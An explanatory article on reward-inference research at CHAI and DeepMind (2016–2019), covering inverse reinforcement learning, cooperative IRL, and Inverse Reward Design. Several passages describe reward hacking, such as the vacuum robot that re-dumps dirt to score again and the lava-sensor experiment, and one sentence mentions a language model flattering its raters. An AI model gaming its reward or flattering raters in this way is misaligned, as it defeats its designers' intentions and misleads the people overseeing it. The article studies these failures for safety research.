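# Reward inference experiments on simulated agents at CHAI and DeepMind, 2016–2019, and what became of them

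## Background: reward functions, inverse reinforcement learning and simulated agents

Reward inference means working out a numerical objective for a machine from evidence about what a person wants. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces those numbers. Between 2016 and 2019, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety team at DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, looked for ways to have the machine learn the rule instead. They did most of their testing in simulation, on grids of squares, Atari games, simulated robots and a cooking game. Some of their ideas were later used in training language models, while others were never used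 outside simulation.

### A robot, a puddle and a charger

The standard model of a task in this field is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists mainly of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also includes where the agent starts, how many steps it has (the horizon), and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come.

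The easiest example is a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares. In one with two rows and three columns, a robot starts in the bottom left square, its charger is in the bottom right, and a puddle fills the square between them. The six squares are the states, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Every move succeeds, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. The reward function subtracts 1 point for each move and another 4 for entering the puddle, and adds 10 for reaching the charger, which ends the run.

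A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. One policy drives straight through the puddle, takes two moves and scores 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. Another goes around by the top row, takes four moves and scores 10 − 4 = 6. The agent's objective is the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

and with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) that means going around. If the puddle cost only 1 point, the straight route would score 7 and the best policy would flip.

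A program can keep the value of every move in a table when there are only six squares. An Atari screen can show far too many different images for that, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, which takes in the image and outputs a choice of action or an estimate of each action's value. Training the network is slow. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which set out DeepMind's research agenda, mentions weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game. No person could grade every move in that much play.

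### Where hand-written rewards go wrong

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells an example of a badly designed reward from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's introductory AI textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each patch it cleans and the room has three dirty patches. If it cleans the room and stops, it gets 3 points. If it then dumps the dirt back on the floor and sucks it up again, it gets another point every two moves for as long as its battery lasts, so the optimal policy is to keep dumping and cleaning.

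The algorithm worked correctly, since it found the policy with the highest return. The designer wanted a clean floor but wrote down a proxy reward, a reward function that differs from what she wants. The robot's behavior is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the given reward in a way the designer did not want.

She can repair this case by rewarding a clean floor instead of acts of cleaning, but only after she has thought of the failure, and most tasks can go wrong in many more ways. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of driving, where a designer would have to list every behavior that matters and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. Machine learning researchers had the same trouble with their own metrics. Leike and colleagues point out that BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, is a poor measure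 of translation quality and gives degenerate results when a program optimizes it directly.

### Inferring the reward from behavior

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behavior, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behavior and looks for the reward function that explains it. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the idea to control engineering, where Rudolf Kalman posed an "inverse optimal control" problem in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input. Within machine learning, the problem goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, gave the first MDP formulation. The learner is given everything in the MDP except the reward function, plus the behavior of an expert it assumes is acting optimally, and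 must find a reward function under which that behavior is optimal.

Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, favored learning the reward function over copying the expert because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose somebody mops the bottom row of the gridworld and spills water in the top one. A robot that has memorized "up, right, right, down" will drive through the new puddle, while one that has learned that it loses 4 points for a puddle and 1 for each move will work out the straight route.

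The trouble is that behavior fits too many reward functions. An observer who watches the robot go around the puddle learns that the puddle costs more than 2 points, since the detour takes two extra moves, and learns nothing else about it. A cost of 3 fits, and so does 3,000. So does a reward of zero everywhere, under which all routes tie and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they characterized it exactly. Write $R$ for the list of rewards of all states, $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $a_1$ for the expert's action. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

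$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state if the expert keeps following the same policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expert's action leads on average to a future at least as valuable as any other action would. It holds when $R$ is zero everywhere, because the left side is then zero. If it holds for some $R$, it also holds for any positive multiple of that $R$.

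To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that put the largest gap between the expert's action and the next best one. Their second heuristic was to prefer rewards that are small and non-zero in only a few states. Both preferences are sensible and make the problem solvable by linear programming, but the expert's behavior provides no evidence for either.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because, as Gleave and Toyer point out, changing the scale of a reward function never changes the best policy. Other differences do change it, often in situations the expert never faced. If avoiding the puddle takes ten extra moves, a robot that gives the puddle a penalty of 3 points drives through it and a robot that gives it a penalty of 3,000 goes around, although both reward functions explained the original demonstration perfectly. Gleave and Toyer note that asking people to compare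 options can avoid this problem but requires more mental work from them.

### Experts who make mistakes

A learner can infer reward from behavior only by assuming how the two are connected, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) stresses. The simplest assumption is that people act perfectly optimally, but they constantly violate it. Suppose a person steers the robot by remote control for ten trips, going around the puddle nine times and through it once. Under the optimality assumption, both routes must be equally good, so either the penalty for the puddle is exactly 2 points or nothing matters at all.

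Most of the research that followed used a softer assumption, the Boltzmann-rational model, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. The person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows her choices approach those of a perfect expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a person as "noisily expert".

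In the gridworld, the first move decides the route. Going up is worth 6 and going right is worth 4, so with $\beta = 1$, and ignoring moves into the wall, the person goes up with probability $e^6/(e^6 + e^4)$, or about 88%. Mistakes that lose more points are less likely. If the puddle took away 12 points instead of 4, going right would be worth −4 and she would do it about once in 22,000 trips.

The same formula lets a learner infer the reward function from the person's choices. A learner might start with two equally likely reward functions, one in which the puddle subtracts 4 points and one in which it is harmless. If the puddle is harmless, going right is worth 8, so the person would go up only 12% of the time. Each trip around the puddle multiplies the odds in favor of the 4-point penalty by $e^2$, about 7.4, and each trip through it divides them by the same factor. After nine trips around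 and one through, the odds are roughly nine million to one, so the one trip through weakens the conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The record is now evidence even against the all-zero reward. Under that reward, the two routes are equally likely on every trip, which gives this record of ten trips a probability of about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 26 under the 4-point penalty.

The model has an obvious hole, though. Double every reward and halve $\beta$, and every prediction stays the same, so behavior cannot tell a person with strong preferences and a clumsy hand from one with mild preferences and a steady one. And the mistakes in the formula are random. Someone who drives through the puddle every time because she cannot see it from where she sits will look like someone who does not mind puddles. (A later proof showed how general this difficulty is: without further assumptions, behavior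 never separates rewards from irrationality.)

Maximum-entropy IRL applies the same exponential to whole paths instead of single moves. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described each path $\zeta$ by a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, gave each feature a weight in a list $\theta$, and set

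$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The justification is the principle of maximum entropy: among all the distributions whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's, take the most spread-out one, because it adds no preference that the data do not support. Learning then means comparing counts. If the demonstrators' paths contain more interstate than the model's paths, the weight on interstate goes up, and the process stops when the counts agree. The two exponential models can disagree. With three equally good paths from A to B, two of which begin on the same road, the move-by-move formula gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the path formula gives a third to each. This version suits worlds without chance. Where outcomes are random, Gleave and Toyer recommend a variant, maximum *causal*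 entropy, because the plain version is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

### Why simulation suited the work

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a map of over 300,000 road segments. They learned weights for 22 features of the roads. On trips held back from training, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the move-by-move exponential model and 72.4% for assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The method was modestly better at predicting routes, but nobody could check whether the learned weights matched the drivers' actual preferences, because the drivers' reward function is not written down anywhere.

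In a simulation it is. The experimenter writes the true reward function, say the one with the 4-point puddle, and keeps it out of the learner's reach. A short program can then play the part of the person: it produces demonstrations by the Boltzmann formula, or, when the learner asks which of two trips was better, it adds up the true points and answers. Afterwards the experimenter trains a robot on whatever reward function the learner came up with and scores that robot by the true one. A learner that puts the puddle at 1 point produces a robot that drives straight through and earns 4 points where 6 were possible, so the cost of its error is exactly 2. (A learner that puts the puddle at 3,000 points earns the full 6, so this grid would not expose that error. The choice of test environment matters.)

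Atari games already provide all this, since the score can serve as the hidden true reward. Leike and colleagues contrast games with tasks such as answering emails or running a business, which have no score and whose objective exists only in the user's intentions. Simulation is also cheap, and crashes in it do no damage, whereas a learner that explores at random would crash a real helicopter on its first flight, as The Gradient remarks.

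The main weakness of these experiments is the simulated human. If a program generates demonstrations with the Boltzmann formula and the learner assumes the same formula, the learner's model of the human is correct by construction. Success then shows that the inference works when its assumption holds, but it is much weaker evidence that it would work with real people. Experiments with human participants therefore deserve more weight than their small number might suggest.

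### The two groups

CHAI opened in August 2016. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that Russell would lead it and that the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, had granted it $5,555,550 over five years. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) lists the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths among his Berkeley collaborators. Russell said at the launch that having robot designers specify values "would probably be a disaster" and that robots should observe and learn from people instead, according to Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values*.

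DeepMind's safety researchers approached the problem from deep reinforcement learning. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) built a set of small environments, each with a reward that the agent sees and a performance function that it does not. The paper calls it a specification problem when the two differ, and a robustness problem when they agree but the agent can still fail, for example because the world has changed since training. The vacuum robot has a specification problem, and reward inference is an attempt to solve such problems. Broadly, CHAI's researchers tended to begin with a model of the person and infer rewards from it on small tasks, while DeepMind's asked which kinds of feedback would still work with large neural networks.

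### What counts as carrying over

Both groups hoped that their methods would work beyond toy tasks, and the largest test of that hope has been the training of language models. Language-model training shares many terms with the earlier work, which makes the influence easy to overstate. Under a stricter test, an idea carried over if language-model training uses the same algorithm to turn human evidence into a reward, even if the network is bigger and the data is text instead of game frames.

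A shared problem is a weaker link. If a language model learns to flatter its raters because flattery earns high marks, its developers face the same problem as in the vacuum robot example, but they are not necessarily using anything CHAI or DeepMind invented. Shared vocabulary is an even weaker link, since anyone can call a failure "reward hacking" without having run a gridworld experiment. The Boltzmann formula may meet the strict test, because reward models, the neural networks that researchers began training on people's comparisons in 2017, use an exponential rule of the same form to turn those comparisons into numbers.

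## 2016: Reward inference as a game between a human and a robot

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the person acts and the learner watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in building a helpful robot that way. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot might adopt the person's reward function as its own. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that she values coffee, but its objective should be that she gets coffee, or it will try to get coffee for itself. The second flaw is that watching is a slow way to learn. A person who knows the robot is learning might explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL leaves out this teaching and these questions because it assumes the person acts as if she were alone.

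They instead modeled the human and the robot as players in a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Later papers call it an assistance game.

### The rules

A CIRL game between a human $H$ and a robot $R$ consists of

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

The game is like an MDP with states $S$, except that two players act, each with their own set of actions, and the transition probabilities $T$ depend on both players' actions. It also adds $\Theta$, the set of things the human might want. Each $\theta$ determines one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Both players know $P_0$, the probability of each combination of starting state and $\theta$.

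The game starts with a state and a $\theta$ drawn from $P_0$, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot has to learn about $\theta$ from what the human does.

The human and the robot share a reward, and a better-informed robot obtains more of it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither activity is rewarded directly.

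### What the robot has to remember

Finding the best pair of policies in a cooperative game like this is generally hard, because each player's best move depends on what the other will do and the two have different information. General algorithms for such games take doubly exponential time. CIRL is an easier case because the human's only private information is the reward function, which she learns at the start.

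The game can be recast as a problem for a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a lookup table, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The human knows $\theta$, so she can look up her action. The coordinator sees which action she took and updates the probabilities that she wants a sandwich or soup. Because the coordinator is unsure of the true state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Each hidden state is a pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of policies in the game, some policy for the coordinator earns the same total reward.

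An optimal decision in any POMDP depends only on the current belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state. Since both players can see $s$, the belief here is a distribution over $\theta$. The robot can therefore forget the history of the game. If ten moves have left it 80% sure of soup, it doesn't matter which moves they were. The human needs to know the state, $\theta$ and the robot's current belief.

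The reduction has two drawbacks. First, the coordinator chooses both the human's strategy and the robot's, so the solution is the best the two could do if they agreed on their strategies before the human saw $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in practice. Second, the number of lookup tables grows exponentially with the number of recipes. With three actions and six recipes there are $3^6 = 729$ tables, and the coordinator must consider each table with each of the robot's actions.

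### Paperclips and staples

One form of the game has a learning phase, in which the human demonstrates, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. If the human demonstrates as an expert, taking whatever action earns the most reward at that moment, the robot's best response is to run IRL and act on what it inferred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the human should demonstrate this way.

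In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Because it has nothing further to learn and the reward is linear in $\theta$, its best option is to act as if $\theta$ were the average of its belief, 0.25. At that value, a batch of 90 staples is worth 67.5 and a mixed batch is worth 50. The robot therefore makes the staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human, less than the 50 the mixed batch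 would have been worth.

If she makes one of each instead, she earns 0.02 less. The robot then infers that $\theta$ is near one half and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. The total for both phases rises from 46.92 to 51.

Making one of each leads to a total reward of 51 whatever $\theta$ is, while two staples lead to $92(1 - \theta)$ and two paperclips to $92\theta$. One of each is therefore the best choice when $\theta$ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that experienced users of such systems will deliberately violate the assumption IRL relies on.

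Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the gain in this example is small, from 69 to about 69.3, because outside that band the human does the same thing either way. One of the paper's peer reviewers, in reviews published by the conference NIPS (2016), asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different actions. In this example it does. If the human could also choose between 90 of one kind and 50 of each, an expert with $\theta = 0.49$ would make the mixed batch herself and the robot could copy her. Teaching is useful when the robot will face choices that an expert's demonstration doesn't cover.

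### The gridworld experiment

That condition holds in the next experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The human and the robot can make the same moves on the same grid, but the robot starts its own run from a random square. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a location both players know. In the first half of the game, the human steers the robot, starting from the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot steers itself using a reward function inferred by maximum-entropy IRL.

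The "human" was an algorithm. In its expert version, it collected as much reward as it could during the demonstration. In its instructive version, it chose the path $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the list of feature totals along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the list that the robot would expect from someone whose reward is $\theta$. The first term is the reward from the demonstration. The second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot about $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the weight of this penalty. On a map with two high-reward areas, the expert demonstration went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was and little else. The instructive demonstration visited both areas.

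Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 reward functions and ran both versions on each. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by optimizing the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Instructive demonstrations gave lower regret with both 3 and 10 features, and the inferred rewards were also closer to the true ones. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

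A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, but one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path, as with the penalties for the puddle. Between these extremes, the behavior the robot expects shifts gradually as $\theta$ changes, so the human can signal how much she cares about something.

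It is hard to say how well these results would hold with people, because the instructive algorithm knew exactly how the robot learned, which no ordinary user does. A second reviewer wondered whether the expert did worse only because it gave a single demonstration. That seems plausible, since several expert demonstrations from different corners would probably have revealed the second high-reward area too. Another reviewer wanted results on real data, which the paper did not include.

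### Noisy humans and larger games

CIRL as first defined also assumed a human who never makes mistakes. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues replaced her with a Boltzmann-rational human. The probability that she takes an action then depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and what the robot should conclude depends on that probability. To handle this circularity, the researchers worked backwards from the end of the game and at each step looked for a human policy and a robot interpretation that were consistent with each other.

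Fisac and colleagues tested the solution on a simulated cooking task with four possible recipes. With a fairly rational human ($\beta = 5$), the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's uncertainty and the robot ran standard IRL. With a very erratic human ($\beta = 1$), the success rates fell to 29% and 24%, respectively. They also pointed out that more than one solution may exist. For example, if the human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, pressing blue to ask for red works just as well as pressing blue to ask for blue, provided both players use the same code.

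Computing the solutions was still slow because of all those lookup tables. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a planner can skip nearly all of them. Suppose the planner is evaluating a plan $\sigma$ for the robot, made up of an action $a^R$ now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the human might do. The human knows $\theta$, so for each $\theta$ the planner can calculate what every human action would lead to and fill in the best one:

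$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

In this formula, $s$ includes $\theta$, and $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ is the value of following the plan from $s$. The number of options per step falls from $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} |A^R|$ to $|A^R|$. With six recipes and three actions each for the human and the robot, it falls from 2,187 to 3. Malik and colleagues proved that the shortcut still finds the optimal policy. To model a human who makes mistakes, they could replace the maximum with a weighted average.

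In their own cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

Some of the behavior in the solutions to these games looks odd. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. The human then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Preparing bread would be useful, but both recipes contain it. When she does nothing, the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. In the three-ingredient games, pairs following the CIRL solution always made the right dish, whereas IRL pairs failed up to half the time.

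Those comparisons change the human and the robot together. Malik and colleagues also tested different pairings of human and robot in a game with four recipes. A "teacher" is a simulated human who follows the CIRL solution, and a "non-teacher" ignores the robot's need to learn. The share of correct meals for each pairing is shown below.

| Actual human | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects rational non-teacher | Robot expects noisy non-teacher |
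|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the benefit came from the human's behavior. When the human taught, a robot designed for a rational human who wasn't teaching did as well as the robots designed for teachers. So for this game at least, the case for CIRL depends on whether people actually teach.

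Malik and colleagues began to address that question with a pilot study of 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each played the cooking game on a computer with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot, once with each robot for each number of recipes from two to five. Over all the games, the CIRL robot was only marginally more successful ($p = 0.08$). It did significantly better with five recipes, a result based on 24 games, and no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" expecting to be taught, which may have influenced their opinions. Several participants said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one said she always tried to rule out wrong recipes quickly.

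### When the robot wrongly expects a lesson

A robot designed to learn from people who are teaching it will sometimes meet people who are simply doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the danger with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a "literal" human, who simply does the task, is equally likely to take either route, while a "pedagogic" human, who is trying to teach, always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

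Now the robot, initially undecided about whether the grass is off limits, sees someone take the pavement. It gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is off limits if it assumes she is literal, and is certain of it if it assumes she is teaching. When she is literal and the grass is fine, a robot that assumes she is teaching wrongly becomes certain half the time that the grass is off limits. Taking a teacher literally only leaves the robot less sure than it could have been.

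Milli and Dragan proved that the asymmetry holds in every game where the players share a payoff. Let $H_0$ and $R_0$ be the literal human and the robot that expects her, and $H_1$ and $R_1$ the pedagogic human and the robot that expects *her*. Then their payoffs $U$ satisfy

$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1).$$

The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is by definition the best response to $H_1$. The second holds because $H_1$ is by definition at least as good a partner for $R_0$ as $H_0$ is. The third holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a teaching-minded robot with a non-teacher.

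They then checked this against real behavior, using demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Participants walked through a gridworld to a goal worth 10 points, across tiles of three colors. Each color was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants earned points only for their own walk, while in the other they also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing it. Participants in the second condition visited more of the safe colors than those in the first, and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

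As the proof predicted, a robot did worse when it assumed that a literal person was teaching than when it assumed that a teacher was acting literally. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. In simulation, with teachers who followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. Real teachers evidently deviated from that model, which described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

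They tried to fix this with a more accurate model of the human, but it made no difference. They also gave a small example in which a more accurate model can even make the inference worse. The robot assigns equal prior probability to two reward functions, A and B. In the data, A produced demonstration $x_1$ twice and $x_2$ once, and B produced $x_2$ twice and $x_3$ four times. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives $x_2$ the same probability under A and B, so observing $x_2$ favors neither. A less accurate model, which swaps B's two frequencies, takes $x_2$ as evidence for B at odds of two to one. Two of the three $x_2$ demonstrations did come from B, so the less accurate model infers the reward better even though it predicts behavior worse.

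### DeepMind's objections

Leike and colleagues credited CIRL with two ideas they shared. The first is that an agent can work towards a reward function it never observes directly, and the second is that finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want is a central part of the problem. They had two objections to using CIRL in practice.

One difficulty is that someone still has to specify the prior, the initial probabilities of the possible reward functions. The prior has to include the right reward function even if the designer couldn't specify that function directly. The experiments avoided this difficulty because the true reward was always one of a few recipes or a weighting of features the robot had been given. If the human wants a dish that isn't on the list, the robot can't infer this from any amount of evidence, because Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero.

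The other objection is that designers cannot tell users which strategy to follow. An optimal pair might agree on a code in which the human's first few moves spell out $\theta$, after which the robot has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But a person who knew $\theta$ well enough to encode it could enter it directly. Noisy models of the human relax the assumption of perfect play, and Milli and Dragan's result suggests that robots should take people literally when in doubt. Neither helps when a person doesn't know her own reward function. In the cooking game, the human cannot say "soup", which stands in for the difficulty people have in stating their preferences, but she still knows perfectly that she wants soup.

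## 2017: Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

In the games above, the human communicates only by acting. Most designers instead write down a reward function, watch what the robot does, and adjust the numbers until the behavior looks right. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argued that the robot should treat the finished reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it.

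"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross dirt and grass, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot later comes across lava, which Alice never thought to penalize, it takes the shortest route, straight through it. Her proxy reward was fine for every map she had in mind, and the robot's mistake was to follow it just as closely on a map she hadn't considered.

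### From the proxy back to the true reward

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better it makes the robot behave, by her own standards, in the training environment. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of moves or of grass squares crossed. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the proxy's weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment. A robot that optimizes $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ produces average feature totals $\tilde\phi$. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is then

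$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that the person is choosing between reward functions instead of actions, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at it. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the true weights is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v)\, dv,$$

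where $v$ runs over all the proxies she could have written and $\phi_v$ is the behavior each would have produced.

Suppose the training environment is the earlier gridworld with grass in place of the puddle, and Alice can choose between two proxies, one that sends the robot across the grass and one that sends it around. The calculation is then the same as when a person steered the robot, so receiving the "around" proxy is exactly as strong evidence as watching her steer it around once.

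The robot can't leave out $\tilde Z$, because without it a candidate reward function that added 100 points to every possible route would seem to explain any proxy extremely well. Dividing by $\tilde Z$ cancels the bonus. But $\tilde Z$ is hard to compute because the integral covers every proxy Alice might have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behavior would result.

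Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, plans for each of them and replaces the integral with a sum. The second integrates over routes instead of proxies, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL. The robot computes what it would do in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behavior as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and infers a reward function from them. The better Alice is assumed to be at designing rewards, the larger $\beta$ is.

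### Walking around the lava

Now the test grid has lava in its middle square. The training grid had none, so no proxy could have led the robot into any. The lava total is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every $\phi_v$, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$. A true reward function that subtracts 8 points for lava explains Alice's choice exactly as well as one that adds 8. Seeing the proxy therefore leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged, even if the proxy explicitly gives lava a weight of zero.

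Suppose the robot draws five lava weights from its belief: −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The straight route is worth 8 plus the lava weight, and the detour is worth 6. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward values the straight route at 8 and drives into the lava. Its uncertainty makes no difference because it acts on the average of its belief, like the robot in the paperclip game. A robot that compares worst cases values the straight route at 0 and the detour at 6, so it takes the detour.

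Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of risk-averse planning. Given sampled weights $w_i$, their robot takes the route

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s).$$

The minimum is taken separately for each square. "Inverse Reward Design" also tested using one worst sample for the whole route, which was much less reliable. It suggests this may be because the square-by-square version needs only one pessimistic sample per type of terrain, while the whole-route version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about everything at once.

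Unlike ordinary planning, worst-case planning also depends on which point is chosen as zero reward. Suppose a robot has two actions and measures rewards relative to the second. The second action is then worth 0 under every sampled reward function, so the robot picks the first only if it scores above 0 under all of them. Measuring relative to the first action makes the robot favor that one instead. "Inverse Reward Design" compared three reference points, and the average features from the training environment worked best. With that reference point, the robot falls back on behavior resembling what it would have done in training.

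### The experiments in Lavaland

The experiments used gridworlds with random layouts, called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The baseline robot optimized the proxy literally, and the measure was the fraction of runs in which a robot entered lava.

The side-effects condition is the lava example above, in which the robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has two sensors that agree about every square in training. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A literal robot whose proxy relies on the first sensor will head for the lava. But a reward function that relies on the second sensor fits Alice's choice just as well, so the risk-averse robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

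Both conditions are easier than the real problem, since real robots rarely have a ready-made feature for the thing their designer forgot. In two harder conditions, the robot instead observed 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The simulated designer's intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and they left out lava. In one condition, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the terrains other than lava. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to label the terrain and assigned a reward to each label.

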